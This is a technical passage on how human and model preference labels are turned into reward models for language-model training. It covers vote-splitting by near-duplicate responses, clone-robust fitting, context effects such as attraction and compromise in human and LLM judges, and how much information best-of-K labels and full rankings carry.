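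Developers usually sample responses instead of fixing the mix, and Proposition 4 in Xu and colleagues covers that case. Suppose a base model writes each of the K responses independently and produces the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$. Within each kind, all responses are equally likely, and the reward model assigns one number to each kind. Let $p$ be the share of labellers who like the majority's kind. If K is at least 3 and

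$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K},$$

then a language model trained on the fitted reward will, as the number of labels grows, almost never produce the majority's kind. Proposition 5 gives the same result for DPO.

$F$ is the average share of majority-type responses in groups that contain both kinds, since groups with only one kind can't show which kind a labeller prefers. If majority-type responses make up an average of 66% of the responses in mixed groups but win only 60% of the time, each one wins less often than an average response, so their fitted reward falls.

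For a base model that writes concise answers 80% of the time, the threshold for groups of three is

$$F = \frac{0.8 - 0.512}{1 - 0.512 - 0.008} = \frac{0.288}{0.48} = 0.6.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for pairs, 0.6 for groups of three, about 0.66 for groups of four and 0.77 for groups of nine. With a 60% majority, the kind of answer the majority prefers therefore gets the higher reward in pairs, an equal reward in groups of three and the lower reward in groups of four, where detailed answers have a fitted worth of about 1.35. Xu and colleagues simulated this population and found that training on pairs produced a model that consistently wrote what the majority liked, while training on larger groups produced one that consistently wrote what the minority liked.

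The threshold rises as the base model gets better at producing popular answers. At $\zeta = 0.5$ it is 0.5 for every group size, so the kind of answer the majority prefers always wins. The error could also change direction between rounds of training. If the first round produced a model that wrote concise answers only 20% of the time, the threshold for new groups of four sampled from it would be 0.34, and the next fit would exaggerate the majority's preference instead of reversing it.

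How far the language model moves depends on the penalty for departing from the base model. In Xu and colleagues' objective, the weight on the reward grows with the number of labels while the penalty stays the same, so the penalty eventually has almost no effect. Developers more often keep the ratio of the two fixed. With groups of four, the optimal model would then write concise answers 75% of the time at a penalty of $\beta = 1$ and 17% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 80% for the base model.

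Some training methods are sensitive to duplicates even when every label compares just two responses. Inclusive learning, which is meant to match the variety of people's preferences, uses a response's log-probability as its reward. Suppose there are 10 possible concise answers and $m$ possible detailed ones. Pairwise labels make each concise answer 1.5 times as probable as each detailed answer, so the model writes a concise answer with probability $15/(15+m)$. This is the intended 60% when $m$ is 10, but only 13% when $m$ is 100. Xu and colleagues suggest that such methods would favour long answers because they have more possible wordings.

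### An experiment from 2023

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 added background. They used two training sets of 800 queries each. One paired a GPT-3.5 response with a GPT-4 response, and the other grouped one GPT-3.5 response with three from GPT-4.

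GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, with instructions to choose the best concise answer 30% of the time and the best answer for someone wanting to learn more 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response in about 70% of queries in both formats. Under IIA, a response that wins 70% of pairs has odds of 7:3, so three of them together should have odds of 21:3 and win 87.5% of the time. Instead, the extra GPT-4 responses took wins from one another, as the two-type model predicts.

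On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, the same score as always choosing GPT-4's response. The one trained on groups of four scored below 50% and tended to give GPT-3.5's responses the higher reward. The formula for fixed groups predicts this reversal because it gives GPT-3.5's response a worth of 9/7 relative to each of GPT-4's.

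The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the same mistake as the simple formula, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers set both the 70:30 disagreement and the three-to-one composition themselves. They report similar results for other prompts but published results for only one, and they didn't train a language model with the faulty reward. The labellers were a single model following one of two instructions. People who like informative answers may care which of the three they get, and the more they care, the less those answers behave like duplicates.

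The paper's closing illustration of IIA contains an arithmetic error. In the example, an annotator chooses a concise response over one informative response with probability 2/5, and the paper states that, under IIA, adding two more informative responses would raise this probability to 2/3. Under IIA, adding competitors can't raise a response's chance of winning. The odds against each informative response stay at 2:3, so the concise response would win with probability 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11, or 18%. A model would predict 2/3 for the concise response against any one informative response if it were fitted to labels in which the concise response still won 2/5 of the time against all three. The error doesn't affect the propositions or the experiment.

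### Duplicates can also distort pairwise fits

Collecting full rankings and using all pairs solves the problem when there are two kinds of response, but it can fail with three. Suppose 70% of labellers rank A, B, C and 30% rank B, C, A, and a developer compares every pair equally often. A beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A 30% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 65%. Now add a near-copy of C that every labeller places next to the original. A's average stays at 70%, but B always beats the copy too, so B's average rises to 77%.

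This changes which response gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that when labellers disagree, a Bradley-Terry fit with a free reward for each response ranks the responses by their average win rate against the others, known in voting theory as the Borda score. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average. So B overtakes A, although the labellers' preferences haven't changed and 70% of them still prefer A to B.

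Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard pairwise fit is not robust to approximate clones. A method is robust in their sense if adding a close enough copy of a response changes the other rewards arbitrarily little and gives the copy almost the same reward as the original.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the failure with descriptions of Paris by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of labeller with different interests in food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest when trained on the original data, but scored those about art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. They caution that the example does not show how common duplicates are, and that a model asked only to describe Paris might not produce answers that divide so neatly by topic.

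### Merging and reweighting

A developer who knows which responses are duplicates can correct for them by counting a win by A or B as a win for one concise answer. The best-of-3 labels then become 60 wins against 40, and the fitted worth of C becomes 2/3. Alternatively, the developer can remove duplicates before labelling or include equal numbers of each kind of response. Deliberately diverse groups, like those in Community Alignment, should have fewer duplicates.

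Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are a matter of degree, so Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight between 0 and 1 instead of classifying it as a copy or not. They represent every possible response as a point in space, and a response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of the weights of its two responses.

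In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a copy very close to the third reduces the third's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the third had alone, and the weights of the other two barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes the pairwise fit robust to approximate clones, provided that similar responses get similar rewards from every labeller. In the Paris example, the weighting kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same with and without the duplicates.

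Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between responses. In Xu and colleagues' model, two responses are duplicates if labellers are indifferent between them, and text similarity is an imperfect guide to whether they are. Two detailed answers may have few words in common and still split votes from the same labellers. Two others may differ only in the date they give for a battle, and a labeller who knows the date will strongly prefer one of them. Merging that pair would discard one of the most useful comparisons in the data.

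Another option is to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted rewards then follow the majority's order whenever its pairwise preferences don't form a cycle. In the example with 70% and 30% of labellers, A beats every other response by majority vote, so it stays first however many copies of C the developer adds.

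This approach requires several labels for each pair, since a single label gives only one labeller's judgement. It also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. Nor can it correct best-of-K labels. In the group of A, B and C, C beats A by 40 to 30 in the winner's pairs, so a majority vote would put them in the wrong order.

### Estimating each type of labeller

The remedies described so far produce one reward for everyone. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models instead gives each type of labeller its own worths and estimates how common each type is. Within a type, the usual Plackett-Luce assumptions apply. In this mixture, the correlation between similar responses comes from not knowing a labeller's type, whereas a correlated probit model includes the correlation in the noise.

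The types are hard to tell apart. Zhao, Piech and Xia's result, described earlier, means that rankings of three responses can't in general identify two types. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four responses. Half the labellers rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. Rankings of only three responses at a time can't distinguish this population from one split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, because every set of three responses produces the same rankings in the same proportions in both populations.

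MoPLEx tries to overcome the limit by lengthening the rankings. A base model writes extra responses, and the method places them, in no particular order, below the ones people ranked. It then alternates between estimating which type produced each ranking and refitting each type's rewards. To save computation, it scores a few responses exactly and approximates the rest.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with a small language model. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and these criteria served as the types. Persona contains pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles. The table gives the percentage of rankings assigned to the right type and the percentage of pairs ordered correctly.

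| | MoPLEx | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right type, UltraFeedback | 70.9 | 27.2 |
| Right type, Persona | 57.1 | 19.6 |
| Pairs in order, UltraFeedback | 75.0 | 63.3 |
| Pairs in order, Persona | 76.4 | 57.7 |

The paper's headline improvements of 43.7% and 15.2% are differences in percentage points. The first is the gap in identifying types on UltraFeedback alone, and the second is the average gap in ordering pairs across both datasets.

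Most of the gain in accuracy at ordering pairs seems to come from allowing for several types. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.5% when Li and colleagues fitted a single type, to 70.7% when they left out the extra responses, and to 71.6% when they replaced the Plackett-Luce model with pairwise comparisons. The last two drops are not much larger than the variation between runs.

The method also doesn't fully match its theory. Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings can identify the types, but the proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which the generated responses come first. MoPLEx always puts those responses at the bottom, so its data contain no such rankings. The researchers checked this assumption about placement with a trained ranking model, and about 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones. The high accuracy is encouraging, but the researchers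 chose data with clearly different types and gave the method the number of types.

Asking each labeller for slightly more information may be a better solution than inventing extra ranks. With only one pairwise choice per person, we can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three, can be enough to identify the types. These results assume additional structure, so they don't contradict Zhao, Piech and Xia. For instance, the result for two comparisons assumes that every labeller's rewards depend on the same known features of the responses.

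A developer who knows the types still has to decide what a single model should write. If the model maximises one correctly ordered reward, it will give everyone concise answers. Drawing several responses from it won't help the 40% who wanted detail. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study this problem for populations that include mixtures of Plackett-Luce preferences. They let each user choose from $k$ responses and prove that a suitably trained model can win at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons against any rival that offers one response. No method can guarantee more in general. With two responses the guarantee is 2/3, whereas repeated sampling from a model that has converged on the majority's favourite may not guarantee much more than 1/2, however many responses are drawn.

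## When companion responses change the judgement itself

In a context effect, the companion responses change how a labeller judges a response. Near-duplicates can split the vote even when every labeller judges each response the same way in every group.

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) gives an example in which a response's score is the average support it gets from its companions. A gets 0.7 from B, 0.5 from C and 0.1 from D, while B gets 0.2 from A, 0.8 from C and 0.9 from D. In a group of A, B and C, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. If D replaces C, A falls to 0.4 and B rises to 0.55, so B now ranks above A although neither text has changed.

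### Attraction, compromise and contrast

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect in 1982. Adding a decoy to a choice between two options makes people more likely to choose one of them, the target. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect, but worse than the other option, the competitor, in only some. Suppose labellers are choosing between a short answer and a detailed one with five sources, and a developer adds a slightly less detailed answer with three sources. Under the attraction effect, some labellers who would have picked the short answer now pick the one with five sources, because it is clearly better than the one with three.

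Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as more people choosing one of two options when an added third option makes it look like a compromise. Labellers split between a 50-word and a 200-word answer might lean towards the 200-word one once the group also includes an 800-word answer.

A contrast effect makes a response seem better beside poor companions and worse beside good ones. An answer with one small mistake might score 7 out of 10 beside answers full of mistakes but 5 beside flawless ones. Contrast can leave the order of responses unchanged, for example when one brilliant response lowers the labeller's opinion of all the others equally.

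### The dispute over the attraction effect

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe products by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or read about at least one attribute instead. None showed an attraction effect, and in a few the decoy seemed to make people avoid the target. When the researchers added a bottled water with an off-putting name, the share choosing the similar, better water fell from 70% to 52%. The competitor's share rose from 30% to 46%, and 2% chose the decoy.

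One experiment varied how the odds were shown while keeping the options the same. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. When the odds appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the risky gamble's share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment with different gambles gave the same pattern (21% to 37% with numbers, 34% to 35% with wheels).

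The result most relevant to AI responses concerns verbal descriptions. An earlier study had found attraction with products described in both words and numbers. Frederick and colleagues reproduced that result with the original materials, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers. Labellers usually compare prose, so this is a reason to expect little attraction. Asking people to supply numbers may not restore the effect. In another gambling experiment, half the participants estimated the odds on each wheel before choosing, and the decoy still had no detectable effect.

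Yang and Lynn also reported failures to replicate the attraction effect in 2014, and Huber, Payne and Puto replied that year. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites the reply for the view that the effect is consistently reproducible when researchers keep the main features of the original design. The paper also cites a 1999 study that found the effect when people judged job candidates on video, without numbers.

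Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. He and Sternthal (2023), in *Beyond Numbers*, accept that the attraction effect is reliable with numerical attributes but not with perceptual ones. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that animals show the effect without reading numerals, and that people show a smaller version when they judge the sizes of shapes. So numbers can't be strictly necessary. None of these experiments asked people to rank AI responses.

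### A test based on the order of two responses

Suppose a developer adds C, a weaker version of B, to a group that contained only A and B. The table shows two ways 100 labellers might react.

| | A and B only | C added, votes split | C added, attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is best | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B is best | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| C is best | – | 15 | 5 |
| A ranks above B | 50 | 50 | 40 |

When votes split, C takes 15 wins from B. This changes the odds between A and B from 1:1 to 10:7, which violates IIA. No labeller has changed their mind about A or B in this case, whereas ten have under attraction.

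The last row separates the two cases. In a random utility model, a third response can't change whether A ranks above B, because it changes neither of their utilities, $u_A$ and $u_B$. Therefore

$$P(A \text{ above } B \text{ in } \{A,B,C\}) = P(u_A > u_B) = P(A \text{ above } B \text{ in } \{A,B,D\}).$$

The proof doesn't require Gumbel noise, independent noise or labellers with the same tastes. If labellers are randomly assigned to the two groups and presentation order is handled the same way in both, a difference between these probabilities shows a context effect.

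Best-of-K labels allow a weaker test. B is the best of A, B and C only if $u_B > u_A$ and $u_B > u_C$, which can't be more likely than $u_B > u_A$ alone. In a random utility model, adding a response can therefore never raise another's chance of winning. This property is called regularity. B's rise from 50 to 55 wins violates it, as did the competitor's gain in the bottled water study. But the test misses many context effects. If C had won 12 times under attraction instead of 5, B would have had 48 wins, and the best-of-3 labels would have been compatible with a split vote. The full rankings would still have shown A above B only 40 times. When one companion replaces another, a response's share of wins can change without any context effect, so only the relative order of A and B is informative.

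The pair-order test still needs about 1,500 rankings of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%. Pooling many prompts helps, but the researcher must decide in advance which response each companion should shift rankings towards. Otherwise, shifts towards A on some prompts can cancel out shifts towards B on others.

### Reversals by Llama 3 judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison with two Llama 3 models as judges. For prompts with four responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, the models ranked responses A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers kept A and B in the same order on the page and counted how often their relative ranking reversed.

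| Judge | C or D shown last | C or D shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

When the judges considered only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates were slightly lower, at 6.0% to 14.6%.

These percentages are not yet evidence of a context effect, because a judge may also reverse itself when it sees the same group twice. If it puts B above A with probability $p$ on each attempt, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A $p$ of about 5.6% would produce reversals 10.5% of the time. So would a judge that chooses at random on 21% of pairs and consistently on the rest.

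The expected amount of this noise depends on how the judge produces its answer. A model that samples its words at random can give a different ranking each time. If it always takes the most probable word, its rankings should be nearly repeatable, and reversals would then have to come from the change of companion. Tripathi and colleagues don't state which method they used for this test or report any repeated runs. The higher rates when C or D comes first suggest that the companion has some influence, perhaps because the judge has already read it when it reaches A and B. But putting C or D first also moves A and B later in the prompt, which could make the judge less consistent.

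Repeating each ranking would settle the matter. Let $p_C$ and $p_D$ be the chances that A ranks above B beside C and beside D. One ranking from each group will disagree about A and B with probability $p_C(1-p_D) + p_D(1-p_C)$. Two rankings of the same group disagree with probability $2p_C(1-p_C)$ or $2p_D(1-p_D)$. Subtracting the average of these two noise rates leaves

$$p_C(1-p_D) + p_D(1-p_C) - p_C(1-p_C) - p_D(1-p_D) = (p_C - p_D)^2.$$

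The excess is zero when the companion makes no difference. It is the square of the shift in probability, so shifts in opposite directions on different prompts don't cancel, but moderate effects look small. If A ranks above B 90% of the time beside C and 70% beside D, the two groups disagree 34% of the time, and the average noise rate is 30%. The 20-point shift therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement. The researcher needs repeats of both groups, because repeats of the first alone would give a noise rate of 18%, and repeats of the second alone would give 42%.

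Noise rates for people can be much higher than the reversal rate in the Llama test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the agreement rate we would expect if each person had a 20% chance of going against their usual preference each time.

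Model judges are also inconsistent on individual items, though their overall results can be stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes ten re-runs of fixed versions of current judges on standard benchmarks. Individual verdicts varied, but no candidate model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes random noise from a leaderboard, but it wouldn't remove a context effect that consistently favoured one kind of response.

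### Decoy experiments on language models

Researchers first looked for the attraction effect in models' choices between products. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave models a cheaper and a more expensive product, each with a price and a quality rating, then added a decoy that resembled one of them. They concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to introduce or strengthen human-like biases.

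Their decoy results don't show a clear attraction effect. A model with that bias should choose each product more often when the decoy resembles it, but none of the seven models in the main results did so for both products. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product 18 percentage points less often when the decoy resembled it and the cheaper product 20 points more often when the decoy resembled that one, so it shifted towards the cheaper product both times. The decoy affected the choices, but didn't consistently shift them towards the product it resembled.

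Valkanova and Yordanov found a clearer pattern when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose job candidates. In one example, one candidate for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. The decoy had two years and five, so it was worse than the first candidate, the target, on both counts. The researchers averaged over all six orders of the candidates and found that adding the decoy raised the target's chance of selection in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4, which violates regularity. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

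GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with three years and six when the third candidate had one year and eight. These were choices between short lists of numbers or qualifications, the format in which people show the attraction effect most reliably. We can't tell from them whether a judge would react the same way to a weaker version of an essay. However, Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant's old CV could act as a decoy for the current one, and a developer could create the same situation by showing a revised response beside its draft.

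*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reported that adding or removing irrelevant alternatives significantly changed models' preferences. More recent experiments have compared the size of such changes with noise.

The most careful of these is a classification experiment, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). It tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts included messages from bank customers, and the options were possible topics. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured the odds of the right answer against its strongest rival before and after adding a third option. They ran every set of options twice and subtracted the noise, using log-odds in a calculation like the one above.

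Every type of added option changed the odds by more than noise could explain. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, or changed the odds by at least 22%. A random utility model can't explain this, because an option that wins 0.1% of the time can take only 0.1 percentage points from the other two. That would change their odds by about 1% if each had a probability of at least 10%. The shifts were about as large in texts whose rival answer had a probability of at least 10%.

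Adding an option similar to the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's probability, the opposite of attraction. When the new option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability hardly changed (65.6% before, 64.0% after), while the paraphrase took 12.4%, mostly from the original wording. This is close to a split vote, so it wouldn't demonstrate a context effect on its own. For similar options, the shift was larger when the added option came first in the list, as in the Llama 3 test.

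Two other studies in 2026 had current models judge longer texts. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, three models each accepted or rejected 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

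The gap looks like a contrast effect, but part of it may arise because each proposal appears only once per batch. After a strong proposal, the remaining 29 are slightly weaker on average, which can produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, even if the judge's verdict on each proposal never changes. The whole interval lies above that figure, so the verdicts probably also influence one another. The judge may be comparing each proposal with the last one or avoiding long runs of the same verdict.

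*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) examined systems in which several AI agents work on a question and see one another's contributions. Judges rated the same answer differently when they also saw these contributions, with some raising their ratings and others lowering them. Excluding ratings where the judge and the answer came from the same model family did not change which judges raised their ratings and which lowered them. Because these shifts can cancel out, a developer who averages several judges could find no overall effect even if every judge is sensitive to context.

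There is little evidence on how companion responses affect people's rankings of AI responses. No published experiment appears to have asked people to rank the same two responses alongside different companions, with repeated rankings to measure noise. Most of what researchers know about human context effects comes from choices between products and gambles.

### Scoring responses one at a time

Scoring each response separately keeps its companions from affecting the score, but earlier responses can still influence a labeller who scores many in a row. A model judge therefore needs a fresh conversation for each response.

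Rajput and colleagues tested the equivalent for their classifier by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding options then had almost no effect on the ratios between the scores. But the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when the options were shown together.

Companion responses can provide useful information. A labeller who reads two answers with different dates for the same battle learns that at least one is wrong, and may check the date. Their opinion of one answer then depends on the other, which is a context effect, but their judgement has improved. The pair-order test can detect this influence but can't show whether it makes the ranking better or worse.

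Comparison can also exaggerate unimportant differences. In their main experiments, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote a judge's less preferred response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions the judge was supposed to check. Separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons produced ties in only 2% to 7%.

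Scores can be unstable even when each response is judged separately, with its companions hidden. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing only the order of items in the scoring instructions changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and rankings for the same pairs of responses and found that the two disagreed about 60% of the time. Most disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

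| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Some of the differences may be context effects. In one case, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense response down. But different people did the two tasks, so personal taste could also explain such cases.

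In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed that difference by having the same 33 people do both tasks. The formats gave the same result for 60% of judgements and opposite preferences for 12%. Two different people using the same format agreed 54% to 59% of the time, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person. The study didn't have people repeat either format, so it can't separate disagreement caused by seeing the other response from ordinary inconsistency.

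The format still affects which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with responses from a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

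## How the number of responses affects the labels

Labels from large and small groups differ even if the labeller judges every response in the same way. The average response wins half the time in pairs but only a ninth of the time in groups of nine. A larger group may also be harder to judge, which would change the labeller's behaviour. Researchers have to allow for the fall in win rate that comes from group size alone before they can measure any such change.

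### The same response in larger groups

Suppose a response has worth 2 and each of its companions has worth 1. The Plackett-Luce model predicts these results:

| Group size | Chance of winning | Average place | Companions it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 9 | 20% | 3.67 | 67% |

An edit that raises a response's worth from 1 to 2 adds 17 percentage points to its chance of winning in a pair, 15 in a group of four and 9 in a group of nine. The share of the other responses that it beats is the same at every group size. That share is therefore a better outcome for comparing groups of different sizes, but measuring it requires full rankings.

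Group size also affects the pairs that developers extract. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), many academic studies have a reward model score several responses and keep only the highest and the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average 1.1 standard deviations apart in groups of two, 2.1 in groups of four and 3.0 in groups of nine. The average gap between the best two responses shrinks over the same group sizes, from 1.1 to 0.7 to 0.6. Larger groups therefore produce training pairs that differ more, but they make it harder to pick the winner.

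### How much one label can record

A best-of-K label picks one of K responses, so it records at most $\log_2 K$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A full ranking picks one of K! orders, so it records at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. For nine responses, this maximum is about 18.5 bits, even though the ranking implies 36 pairwise comparisons.

A ranking produces more pairs than the labeller has to judge, because many pairs follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Four responses form six pairs, and six independent comparisons could turn out in 64 ways, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders. A labeller comparing two responses at a time can rank nine with at most 19 comparisons, and the other 17 or more of the 36 pairs follow from those.

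Bits are only an upper limit. A labeller who ranked responses at random would produce labels with the most bits and no information about quality. A more useful measure is Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large number of labels can pin down the rewards. In the Plackett-Luce model, a choice of the best response gives information about the difference between two rewards equal to the product of the two responses' chances of winning. For two equally good responses on their own, this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In a group of K equally good responses, it is $1/K^2$ for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Adding these up and dividing by 1/4 gives the value of a best-of-K label in independent pairwise labels:

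$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot 4 = \frac{2(K-1)}{K}.$$

The value of a best-of-K choice never reaches 2, however large the group. A full ranking consists of a best-of-K choice, then a best-of-(K − 1) choice, and so on down to a choice between two, so its value is the sum of the values of those choices. For four responses, that is 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
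| Best-of-K label, maximum bits | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Full ranking, maximum bits | 1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Pairs implied by a full ranking | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Best-of-K label, value in independent pairs | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, value in independent pairs | 1 | 3.8 | 12.3 |

The last two rows assume equally good responses. When one response is obviously better than another, comparing them adds less.

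Research on algorithms that choose which items to compare has reached similar conclusions. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that finding a nearly best item from winners alone takes about as many labels with large groups as with pairs. Such results ignore constant factors, so a best-of-K label could still be worth nearly two pairwise labels. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that learning is about m times as fast when the labeller ranks the top m items instead of naming only the winner.

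*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports an experiment with simulated driving and lunar landing in which an algorithm that learned from rankings of three options did as well as one that learned only which of five was best. Under the formula for equally good options, a ranking of three is worth 2.3 pairs and a best-of-5 label is worth 1.6.

Best-of-K labels look even worse if labellers spend most of their time reading. A labeller who picks the best of nine responses produces the equivalent of 1.8 pairwise labels, or 0.2 per response read. A pairwise label gives 0.5 per response read, and a full ranking of nine gives about 1.4.

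### Why 36 pairs are not 36 observations

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information from correlated observations with the design effect. If m observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be if they were independent. Suppose a developer wants to know how often the longer response wins, and one labeller's taste for length gives the 36 pairs in a ranking a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.2 = 8, so the 36 pairs count as only 4.5 independent ones.

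Equal correlation is a simplification. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the labeller has no such taste. A beats B half the time and beats both B and C a third of the time. If A's results against B and C were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. The correlation between those two results is therefore 1/3. The results of A against B and C against D, which share no response, are uncorrelated.

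The important correlation for estimating rewards is among comparisons that involve the same response. In a group of nine, response A appears in eight comparisons, each with a correlation of 1/3 with the others, so the design effect is 1 + 7/3 = 10/3. The group's 36 pairs therefore count as 10.8 independent pairs. In a group of four, the design effect is 5/3, so the six pairs count as 3.6.

Correlated pairs also caused OpenAI's reward model to overfit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model needed only a single pass to begin fitting peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new responses. Each response in a group of nine appears in eight pairs, so shuffling let it influence up to eight separate updates.

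Keeping each prompt's pairs together in a single batch element stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, because the reward model scored each response only once and reused that score in every pair containing it.

The same calculation suggests that a group of nine equally good responses should have three times the weight of a group of four, because it has three times the information (10.8 against 3.6). This lies between OpenAI's equal weights and the sixfold weight that would come from counting every pair. If the labeller's taste strongly influenced the whole ranking, the best weight would be closer to OpenAI's.

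### Whole rankings or split pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into all their pairs. They assumed that the Plackett-Luce model holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Both methods converge on the true reward, and fitting whole rankings is at least as precise as splitting them when there are many labels.

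When the responses are equally good, using the full likelihood gives a modest gain over splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses carries as much information as 3.8 independent pairs if the developer uses the full likelihood and 3.6 if they split the ranking, a loss of 6%. For a ranking of nine, the values are 12.3 and 10.8, a loss of about 12%.

Researchers took longer to show in theory that larger groups help at all. Zhu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error when using the full likelihood, and this limit grows with $K^2$. Taken literally, it would mean that longer rankings make learning harder. Zhu and colleagues think the limit is probably loose and the actual error is much smaller. Two later analyses by other researchers had limits that grew with $K^3$.

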